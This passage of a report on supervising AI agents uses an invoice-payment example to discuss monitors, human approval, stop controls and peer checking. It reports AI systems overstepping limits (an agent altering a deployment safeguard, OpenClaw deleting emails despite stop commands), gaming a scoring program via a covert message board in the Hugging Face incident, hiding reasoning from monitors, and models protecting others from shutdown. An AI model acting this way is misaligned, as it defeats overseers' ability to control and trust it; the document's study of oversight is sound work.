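Agents can also ignore advice, which caused 37% of the failures in a sample of runs that did not recover. A reminder may get the invoice agent out of a loop, but it is not enough to protect the bank account. The right reminders also depend on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (in 13.2% of runs, against 18.7%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6%, against 2.2%).

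### While an alert waits

A supervisor that reads the log only after a session ends can detect the €4,800 payment but can't prevent it. It is then doing the work of an evaluator with access to the log.

Even a supervisor that reads during the run acts with some delay. OpenAI's August system for monitoring its own research starts with detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious concerns, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

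So even if everyone meets the targets, the agent may keep acting for up to an hour. An invoice agent that made a payment every two minutes could make 30 in that hour, totalling up to €150,000 without exceeding its limits. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions a real case in which an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

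The alternative is to stop the agent first and ask afterwards, as OpenAI's monitor for customers does. OpenAI warns that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. If a false alarm pauses the invoice agent at two in the morning, the agent does no more work that night. A compromise would be to hold back only the actions that nobody can undo. While an alert awaited review, the agent could keep matching invoices but could not pay them. This seems sensible for a wholesaler, though neither OpenAI nor Meta has published a test of it. The operator would also have to identify in advance which of the agent's tools can do permanent harm.

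### What watching costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power models use when they run) of the workloads it covers, and that the figure varies a lot between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute monitoring adds overall.

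A supervisor can reduce overhead by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this method to cut the overhead of classifiers that look for policy violations in its models' outputs from 23% to about 1%. The same saving may not be possible for long runs, because the thorough check runs only if the light one flags something, and no single payment in the €18,000 case looks suspicious.

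Keeping the log is expensive too. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if a bank used agents to take on new clients, recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much to store and process, and the records would be spread across parties that don't share them. They recommend watching high-stakes agents closely and others lightly, and they cite computer network monitoring, where engineers may log only one packet in a thousand. Sampling like this can show how often something goes wrong, but it is a poor way to stop a particular payment, because at that rate the supervisor would miss it 999 times in 1,000. Somebody also has to deal with the alerts, and people stop reading them carefully when most are false.

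### Written reasoning as evidence

Seeing an agent's reasoning helps a supervisor most when the agent's actions are ambiguous. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without it. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to recognise from actions alone. If an agent does poor work on a safety test, for example, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. Its reasoning can help to settle that, although The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives.

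In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how far monitors could rely on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with that of earlier models. The model is less likely to write down anything incriminating and better at controlling what it writes. It can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

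OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is probably true. In simulated office work without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, Astra caused misaligned outcomes in 3.4% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.8%. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor also raised fewer serious flags for Astra (34) than for GPT-5.6 Sol (73). The drop in flags would be poor evidence on its own, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the models' reasoning. That reasoning had become less informative, which would reduce the number of flags even if behaviour had not improved.

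The trend may continue for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it is still investigating what did. An operator whose supervisor relies on the model's reasoning should test how well the supervisor works without it, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

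### What a supervisor cannot check

A supervisor's only information about the world comes from its log. When the invoice agent writes to a supplier about a discrepancy, the log shows that the mail server accepted the message, but not that the supplier took offence and now wants payment in advance. If the agent's request sets off work in another firm's system, the record of that work stays with the other firm.

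A supervisor also lacks facts that only the user knows. The controller may have agreed by telephone to pay the €18,000 in four instalments, in which case the pattern that looks suspicious in the table is what she wanted. OpenAI's monitor reserves its second-highest severity level for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, which is a judgement about a typical user. In one simulated case, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed only the main version of the code to go live, so Astra altered the safeguard, and the monitor flagged the change. Most users would probably object, but someone in an emergency might have said yes, so the monitor could only pause and ask.

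Slow change across separate runs is probably the hardest to detect. Suppose the wholesaler starts a new run each month, and the agent writes off €300 of unexplained differences in January, €450 in February and €700 in March. A supervisor that starts afresh with each run checks only one month's sum, which is small and plausible every time. Wink's definition of recovery covers 15 steps, and the monitor that OpenAI described in July follows a single session's trajectory. Someone would have to compare the months to notice the growth, and the ledger would be a better place to do that than the logs.

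## People as supervisors: approval, sampling and stopping

A person knows things that are not recorded in the log, such as a telephone agreement to pay the €18,000 in instalments. The controller could use that knowledge to approve the agent's actions beforehand, check a sample of them afterwards, or interrupt the run. "Human oversight" can mean any of these jobs, and people fail at them for different reasons.

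### Approving actions beforehand

Suppose the agent asks permission for everything it does and makes 400 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, the controller spends 3 hours 20 minutes answering them, and 30 seconds is barely long enough to compare an invoice with its purchase order. At two minutes each, the requests would take over 13 hours.

In practice people answer faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to decide on every action took about 8 seconds per decision and approved 40% of the actions outside the task. Some of those approvals were reasonable. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 35%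 let it read private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as what happens when people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Claude Code users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader might approve just as many.

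A test that includes deliberately dangerous requests is more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 30 seconds per request, the controller would reach her fiftieth request in 25 minutes.

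The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so differences between testers, rather than fatigue, could explain part of the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, in which a model reviews each action instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands it would have blocked in that test. The testers' low refusal rate is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on prompts to stop dangerous commands.

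Asking people for approval more often could reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who pays less attention with each request, and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions. The study had no human subjects. Attackers might exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

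About half of active command-line users of Claude Code have written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with these prompts bypassed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the only alternative that commercial agents offer is often an automatic reviewer that users have little or no control over.

In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never" for one of four kinds of action, such as spending money. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions that the assistant asked them about. Yan added later recruits to this group alone, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already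 dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show that.

### What happens to code review

Much of the evidence on how people approve larger pieces of work comes from code review. A programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can examine before it takes effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Partway through, the company set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer with AI. The total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from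 about 19% to 84%.

Quality did not visibly collapse. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before and were not unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix, though He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to receive human review, and their reviews took about 20% longer. This suggests that reviewers were short of time rather than too trusting of AI.

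Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation. In projects that received work from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's, which suggests that AI-written code was not being singled out for neglect. The records also don't show who read the code without commenting.

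About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of those on people's work. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate the code.

Reviewers may work harder on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, but He and colleagues found no such difference. The studies agree more about the shortage of human review than about its cause. Neither He and colleagues nor Duma and colleagues measured how many mistakes reviewers caught.

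### Authorising a task and approving its operations

An attentive person can approve every step and still get a result she never wanted. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that people authorise a task in ordinary language, while agents request approval for single operations. The harm may come from the whole sequence, so a record of dozens of approvals may not show what the operations would do together.

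Suppose there were no telephone agreement about the €18,000 invoice. The agent asks the controller four times whether it may pay €4,500 to a supplier she knows, and she says yes each time. Each answer is reasonable, but she never has to decide whether to pay €18,000. The month-end write-offs have the same problem. She would probably reject a plan to "write off everything that does not match", but might well approve 60 small write-offs that arrive one at a time.

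Asking her about the invoice total or the plan would address what she cares about. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that people engage more when the question is about what they want done. It doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes, since they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something extra.

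Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers planned with agents and set limits beforehand, then watched the runs and reviewed the results. Some treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. A controller who approves a plan still needs a check that the payments match it.

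### Sampling actions afterwards

When people review only 68% of changes, they are already sampling, though probably not at random. With a random sample, the controller can calculate how likely she is to find a fault. If a proportion p of the agent's actions are faulty and she checks n of them, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n, so her chance of seeing at least one fault is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

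| Faulty actions | Chance of seeing one in 50 samples | Chance of seeing one in 300 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% |

If she spends two minutes on each action, 300 samples take ten hours, or half an hour per working day over a month. That is far less than 3 hours 20 minutes a day, even though she spends four times as long on each one. But the formula assumes that she recognises every fault she looks at. If she recognises only half, 300 samples give her a 78% chance of spotting a 1-in-100 fault, not 95%.

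Sampling works well for mistakes that repeat. The false 5% discount affects every payment to one supplier, so finding one underpayment leads her to the note that caused them all. A sample of 300 actions with no errors would also be fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% of the actions are faulty.

Random sampling offers almost no protection against one rare disaster. At 400 actions a day, the agent takes 8,000 in a month of 20 working days. If one of them sends €4,800 to a forger, a random sample of 300 has less than a 4% chance of including it. Even if the supervisor finds it, the money has already gone. A low fault rate doesn't help much if a single fault can cost more than all the others together. She needs to check every payment to a new or changed bank account before it leaves.

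### How automation wears down its overseers

Both approval and sampling depend on the controller recognising a mistake when she sees it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation removes the practice that maintains this ability. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Their designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed.

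Taking over requires skills that fade without use. After months of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner when a fault demands better than average skill. He also lacks a current understanding of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a sense of what the plant was doing.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

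She was also somewhat concerned about the next generation of overseers. The first overseers of an automated plant had run it by hand and still relied on that experience, which their successors would lack. Similarly, a controller who has reconciled freight invoices herself might find 19 timing differences suspicious, while someone who has only read the agent's summaries might not.

She recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She also wanted alarms for rare events and automatic shutdown wherever stopping was simple and cheap. She suspected that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

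Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to do her own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them. She copes by taking shortcuts. For example, developers in Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, but the BOBA-Bench results show that this is a poor assumption.

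Over time, handing work to an agent may weaken the skills a supervisor needs to judge that work. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills and reduced critical thinking, and one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approval, tired users who approve confident, easily skimmed summaries will teach the agents to produce more of them.

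The evidence gets weaker along this chain. The planted-command test supports the claim about fatigue, with the reservations above. Much of the evidence on skill loss comes from work other than supervising agents, such as writing essays, which is quite different from checking a payment. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

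They propose changes for both developers and employers. Software could ask the user to record her own view before showing her the agent's recommendation, group related actions into one review, and automate checks that need no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also measure how well staff oversee the agent, by tracking whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or by planting known errors to see who catches them.

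Each remedy has some research behind it or extends earlier work, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test the combination. They acknowledge that users may dislike the added friction and that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. Planted errors also conflict with Bainbridge's warning that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Telling the controller afterwards which errors were planted might avoid this. Planting a few forged invoices each month would then let the wholesaler estimate how many real forgeries the controller misses.

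### A stop that reaches the process

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, but to take no action until she told it to. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she had come to trust the agent after using it on a smaller test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she believes its size triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier parts of the conversation to make room. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her account that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

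The OpenClaw agent began deleting Yue's emails. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended the process. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Yue noticed the mistake, decided correctly what to do and acted quickly. Her messages failed because they depended on the agent obeying them. The agent may have read them and carried on, or the harness may not have delivered them in time. Ending the process worked because it did not depend on the agent's response. A stop button for the invoice agent should end the process, and preferably also withdraw the agent's access to the bank.

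Even a stop command sent to the harness can fail to stop an action already under way. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which someone pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for interrupting a program, while the agent was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took effect in all three trials. The paper recommends killing the whole group of running processes, starting no new tools, withdrawing open approval requests and stopping any helper agents. Operators should test stopping at different moments, including while a tool is running or a request is awaiting approval.

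A stop control also depends on someone using it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts the death of a man trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. In a separate analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, Perez found no stop in about 80% of them. The incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop them. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

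The controller is more likely to act in time if she needs nobody's permission and a mistaken stop does little harm. If the agent can resume where it paused, she can stop it first and investigate afterwards. She can't do this while she is asleep, so overnight a program or a trajectory monitor has to pause the run and alert her.

### Judging intentions and exceptions

People remain the best judges of some questions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that agents need human input when a decision requires human authority, judgement about the context, or a clearer statement of what the user wants. Only the controller can say whether she wanted the invoices explained or just an empty list of unmatched items. Bainbridge also thought people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure.

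This is a good argument for approval if the controller has few decisions to make. Reviewing ten requests a day for five minutes each takes her 50 minutes, and each request gets ten times as long as it would if she reviewed 400 for 30 seconds each. Those ten should be plans, unclear instructions, exceptions and irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, for example, describes an engineer who lets auto mode handle all his own coding but reviews Claude's actions himself when they affect other teams.

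The argument supports sampling less strongly, because a program can do many of the comparisons between invoices, orders and payments, although the controller may notice a pattern that goes against her wishes. It barely supports relying on her to interrupt a run, since knowing what she wants does not make her faster or keep her awake. Once a monitor has paused the run, however, she is well placed to decide whether it should continue, which is a form of approval. Giving her every prompt is therefore a poor way to meet a legal duty to provide human oversight.

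Someone still has to choose which ten requests she sees. If the agent sends her only the requests it finds doubtful, it will not send the forged bank details, because it has classified them as genuine. Fixed rules are safer for the most serious risks. For example, the rules could require the agent to send her every change of bank details and every write-off above €100, however confident it is.

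## Peers: agents that check one another

The invoice agent classified the forged bank details as genuine because nothing in its own files contradicted them. Suppose the wholesaler also runs a purchasing agent, which negotiates with suppliers and keeps the signed contracts, including one that gives the supplier's real account number. If somebody showed it the new details, the purchasing agent could recognise the forgery more easily than an evaluator that reads the ledger or a supervisor that reads the invoice agent's log.

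A peer like this can do four jobs. It can test a claim that another agent makes to it, such as that a supplier has changed banks. It can also review another agent's work, help establish which agent caused a failure, or take over from an agent that has stopped working properly. Its local information is useful for all four, but checking competes with its own task of placing orders. It has no power to stop a payment. If it runs on the same model as the invoice agent, it may also judge that agent's work leniently, as models do with their own work.

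### Testing a colleague's claim

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents had to cooperate, bargain or compete. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation, kept its own documents and credentials in a separate container, and could reach the others only by message. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent in any run went back to a source to check a factual claim that a peer had made. Agents occasionally redid a calculation, but they accepted what their peers told them about files, websites and the peers' own abilities.

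In one test, a team of agents had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup, and only one of them could reach the web. That agent tried its built-in browsing tool twice, was refused both times, and told the others it had no access. The team scored zero, although a simple command-line request would have worked, as an agent in the same position found in another run.

Agents also treated a peer's report of evidence as the evidence itself. One lead agent filed its answer based on "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. The quotations were genuine, but the agent would have had the same grounds for filing if a peer had invented them. At the wholesaler, the invoice agent might tell the purchasing agent that a supplier gives a standing 5% discount. If the purchasing agent copies this into its own notes, both agents' files will contain the claim, which will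 look like confirmation to anyone who compares them later.

Often an agent does not contact the right peer. In the legal tasks, a lead agent's decision to ask its colleagues depended mainly on whether the instructions named the documents they held. One lead reported that nobody had provided an expert report, but a colleague it had never contacted had one. The purchasing agent's contracts therefore offer little protection if the invoice agent has to think of asking about them.

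An agent may notice a contradiction and still fail to get it corrected. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent's records showed that the attack had come through one machine, but the lead agent, under private instructions to cover this up, had isolated another. The analyst objected, and the lead refused to change the target. The analyst then entered the wrong machine in its own final form, even though its written account named the right one. In another task, a security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway.

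Checks did happen when the rules of the interaction required them. In one task, an automatic comparison rejected a result whose figures did not match. In another, the two copies of a cloud contract had to match, and the agents negotiating it read the terms back to each other before filing. For the wholesaler, this suggests having the payment system compare each account number with the contract and reject any that differ, instead of relying on one agent to ask another.

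Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only to show which failures occur, not how often, and their partly automated tagging may have missed some cases. Some agents were also instructed to deceive, which would be unusual inside one firm. But agents didn't re-check each other's facts in the cooperative tasks either, so working for the same firm probably isn't enough to make them do it.

### Reviewing work and replacing a failed agent

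*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a harness that enforces peer review. Before a team starts work, a model decides which agents will review which others, and writes criteria based on what each reviewer needs for its own role. The harness attaches a program called a resilient proxy to each agent, and every message between agents passes through these proxies. If a review finds a fault, the proxy returns the comments and the reviewed agent tries again. After too many failed attempts, or if the agent doesn't answer in time, a separate "meta-agent" creates a replacement with a revised description of the role.

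This makes a peer's objection binding, unlike the "BLOCK" message, because unsatisfactory work does not move on. But the authority comes from the harness. The reviewing agent has in effect become an evaluator, and the proxy and meta-agent do part of a supervisor's job. No existing peer takes over the failed agent's work.

Lee and colleagues tested MA-Mesh on software development, tool use and science questions. They planted faults by shutting down agents at random, scrambling the words in their instructions, scrambling their outputs, or doing all three. Their main baseline was C+I, an earlier system that adds agents to challenge and inspect the others' work. MA-Mesh's accuracy was 6.7 percentage points higher than C+I's without planted faults and 32.5 points higher with them.

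But C+I was often not the strongest competitor. MA-Mesh's average advantage falls to about 21.5 points when compared with the best other system in each of the 16 tests with faults. That is still large, and removing parts of MA-Mesh indicates where the advantage comes from. The table gives accuracy on the web development tasks.

| Version of MA-Mesh | No planted faults | All three kinds of fault |
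|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.7% | 49.8% |
| Without peer review | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Without replacement | 52.5% | 4.1% |
| Without either | 46.1% | 0% |

Peer review helped more when nobody had sabotaged the team, and replacement helped more when agents were being shut down. The proxies detected every shutdown, but a timer can do that without a peer's judgement. Scrambled words are also easier to notice than a plausible 5% discount. When Lee and colleagues planted misleading content instead, the proxies identified 52% to 93% of the affected agents, depending on the test.

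The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, and assumed that the proxies and meta-agent never fail. Review and replacement were cheap, at about a third of the $0.17 cost per task.

Replacing an agent that has been changing a live system is probably harder. If a new invoice agent inherits the old supplier notes, it will underpay by 5% as well. The new agent must also know which payments its predecessor sent, or it might send them again. The benchmark tasks were to produce a program or an answer, so they hardly test this.

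### Finding out who caused a failure

If the ledger is wrong at the end of the month, the controller needs to know whether the invoice agent misread a contract or the purchasing agent recorded the wrong terms. Otherwise she may correct the wrong agent. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can identify the source of a failure themselves. A model first lists every component that could be at fault, including people and equipment. Each agent then reviews its part of the session, writes a report on its own conduct and that of others, and votes privately on which component caused the failure. In the full version of the method, the agents also read one another's reports and question one another before they vote.

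The baseline was a single model that read the whole record and named the agent at fault. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran the comparison with three models on 121 failures from ordinary agent teams, 150 trials of a simulated clinic for children with cerebral palsy, and 102 trials of a simulated trading firm with twelve agents. The table shows averages across the three models.

| Failures to explain | One model reads everything | Agents vote independently | Agents read all reports, then vote | Agents also question one another |
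|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent teams | 36% | 51% | 51% | 54% |
| Clinic | 21% | 47% | 45% | 30% |
| Trading firm | 42% | 78% | 42% | 55% |

Independent voting beat the single model in all nine combinations of model and test, and the difference was significant in eight. At the trading firm, sharing the reports removed the whole advantage. Most agents there mentioned a harmless oddity in the sessions, a data feed that reported financial results from the future. An agent voting alone usually named the component that had caused the failure. After reading that the other agents had all flagged the analyst who used the feed, it often added that analyst to its vote. Although the analyst had not caused the failure, it could then receive as many votes as the component that had, or more.

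The agents had started to look for what was odd in the session instead of what had caused the failure. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the twelve agents never voted unanimously before they read the reports, but did in 55% of cases afterwards. Questioning one another reduced this agreement but did not restore the lost accuracy. It also required many more tokens. At the trading firm, the full version used 78 to 111 times as many tokens as the single model, compared with 14 to 23 times for independent voting.

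The comparison with the single model somewhat favors the agents. The tally listed as many components as were actually at fault, a number an operator would not know. The single model also had only one attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The more useful result is that sharing the reports did so much damage, which neither point explains. The controller should collect each agent's report before that agent can read the others'.

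One planted fault was an agent that pretended to argue for an investment while undermining the case for it. The full version identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs, which suggests that peers are poor at finding an agent that appears to do its job. The method also works only after the session has ended.

### Whether teams contain errors or multiply them

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with matched computing budgets. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated one another, which is the closest of the four to peers checking peers. Centralised teams had a coordinator, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some exchange between peers.

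The best-known result, from Kim and colleagues, is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean 17 times as many failures, because their teams had at most four agents. Suppose each of n agents gets its part wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than np, so it fails at most n times as often as one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives this bound and then cites the same 17.2. If a coordinator catches a share d of the mistakes, the limit falls to n(1 − d).

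Kim and colleagues explain in their revised version that the 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. Failure rates on the tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time on average and independent teams 37.0%, so the failure rate rose from 53.4% to 63.0%, a factor of 1.18. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure did not help predict performance (p = 0.658).

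| Team | Error amplification, by extra work | Extra tokens | Success in financial analysis, relative to one agent | Success in planning, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 58% | +57% | −70% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 263% | +75% | −42% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 515% | +73% | −39% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 285% | +81% | −50% |

Some checking seems better than none, but the results don't show that a coordinator generally beats peers. Peers that debated did almost as well as a centralised team on financial analysis and slightly less badly on planning. The kind of task mattered more than whether the team had a coordinator. Several agents could research a company in parallel, but the planning tasks (making objects in the game Minecraft) often needed only a few steps in a fixed order, so splitting them up just added messages. Across all six benchmarks, the average gain from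 using a team was about zero.

Peers can also spread a mistake through a team. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an agent as more likely to accept an error when more of its colleagues have accepted it. If one exposure has a 20% chance of convincing an agent, three separate exposures have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). When the experimenters planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a chain, the error spread down the chain step by step.

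Better models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models reach near-total consensus and correct almost nothing, while smaller ones stay more independent. If so, upgrading to a larger model could improve every agent and still weaken the checks between them. The POIROT results give this argument only mixed support. After reading the shared reports, agents running on the smaller of two related models voted unanimously more often than those running on the larger one in two of the three tests.

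### Peers in the Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show what can happen when peers pass a bad plan to one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days the three spent at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI risk. For the hacking test, OpenAI had put each agent in a separate sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board.

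The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it. Their apparent motive was to find out how the scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

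The agents shared local information, which makes peers useful as checkers, but here each discovery helped the others go further. At least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another was acting maliciously. It had no authority over the rest, and they carried on without it. An agent can also refuse without reporting the problem, and no warning from an agent stopped the hack before it had lasted several days. A peer that objects needs a way to reach a person or program that can pause the whole group, preferably one that the group can't interfere with.

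The incident also weakens the case for relying on agents' own records afterwards, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could redact their report, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note.

In separate experiments published in 2026, models sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown, though outside researchers cautioned against interpreting this as loyalty.

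### Handovers, records and shared premises

A peer is best placed to check work that it receives and has to use. If the invoice agent tells the purchasing agent that it has settled an order, the purchasing agent can see whether the order number, supplier and amount are there and make sense. It quickly notices if any of these details are missing, because it needs them to do its own job.

A peer can also find contradictions by checking another agent's work against records that agent doesn't have. The contract would expose the forged account number, and the supplier's original offer would show that the 5% discount applied only once. A warehouse agent with a list of deliveries might find that some of the 19 freight invoices were for goods that never arrived. In each case, the harness should trigger the comparison and hold the payment if the records don't match. Otherwise the check depends on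 one agent asking a question that agents rarely ask and another accepting the answer.

Peers can't find a mistake in a premise they share. If the forger also emails the purchasing agent, and that agent updates the contract file, the two agents will agree on the wrong account. Using different models might help if one is more likely to flag the email, but not if both look up the account in the same altered file. Someone would have to call the supplier on a number from an older, independent record.

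We also can't rely on peers to judge whether their joint goal is acceptable. If both agents are trying to clear the unmatched items by the 31st, the purchasing agent may help by confirming that each small difference is safe to write off. The controller may then not have what she wanted, even if every handover between the agents is complete and every record matches.

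## Rollback: undoing what an agent has done

Suppose the forged email reaches both agents on Monday morning. The invoice agent copies the false account number into its notes, the purchasing agent updates the contract file, and that afternoon €4,800 leaves the company's bank account. On Tuesday the real supplier phones to ask where its money is, and the controller realizes something is wrong and wants to undo it.

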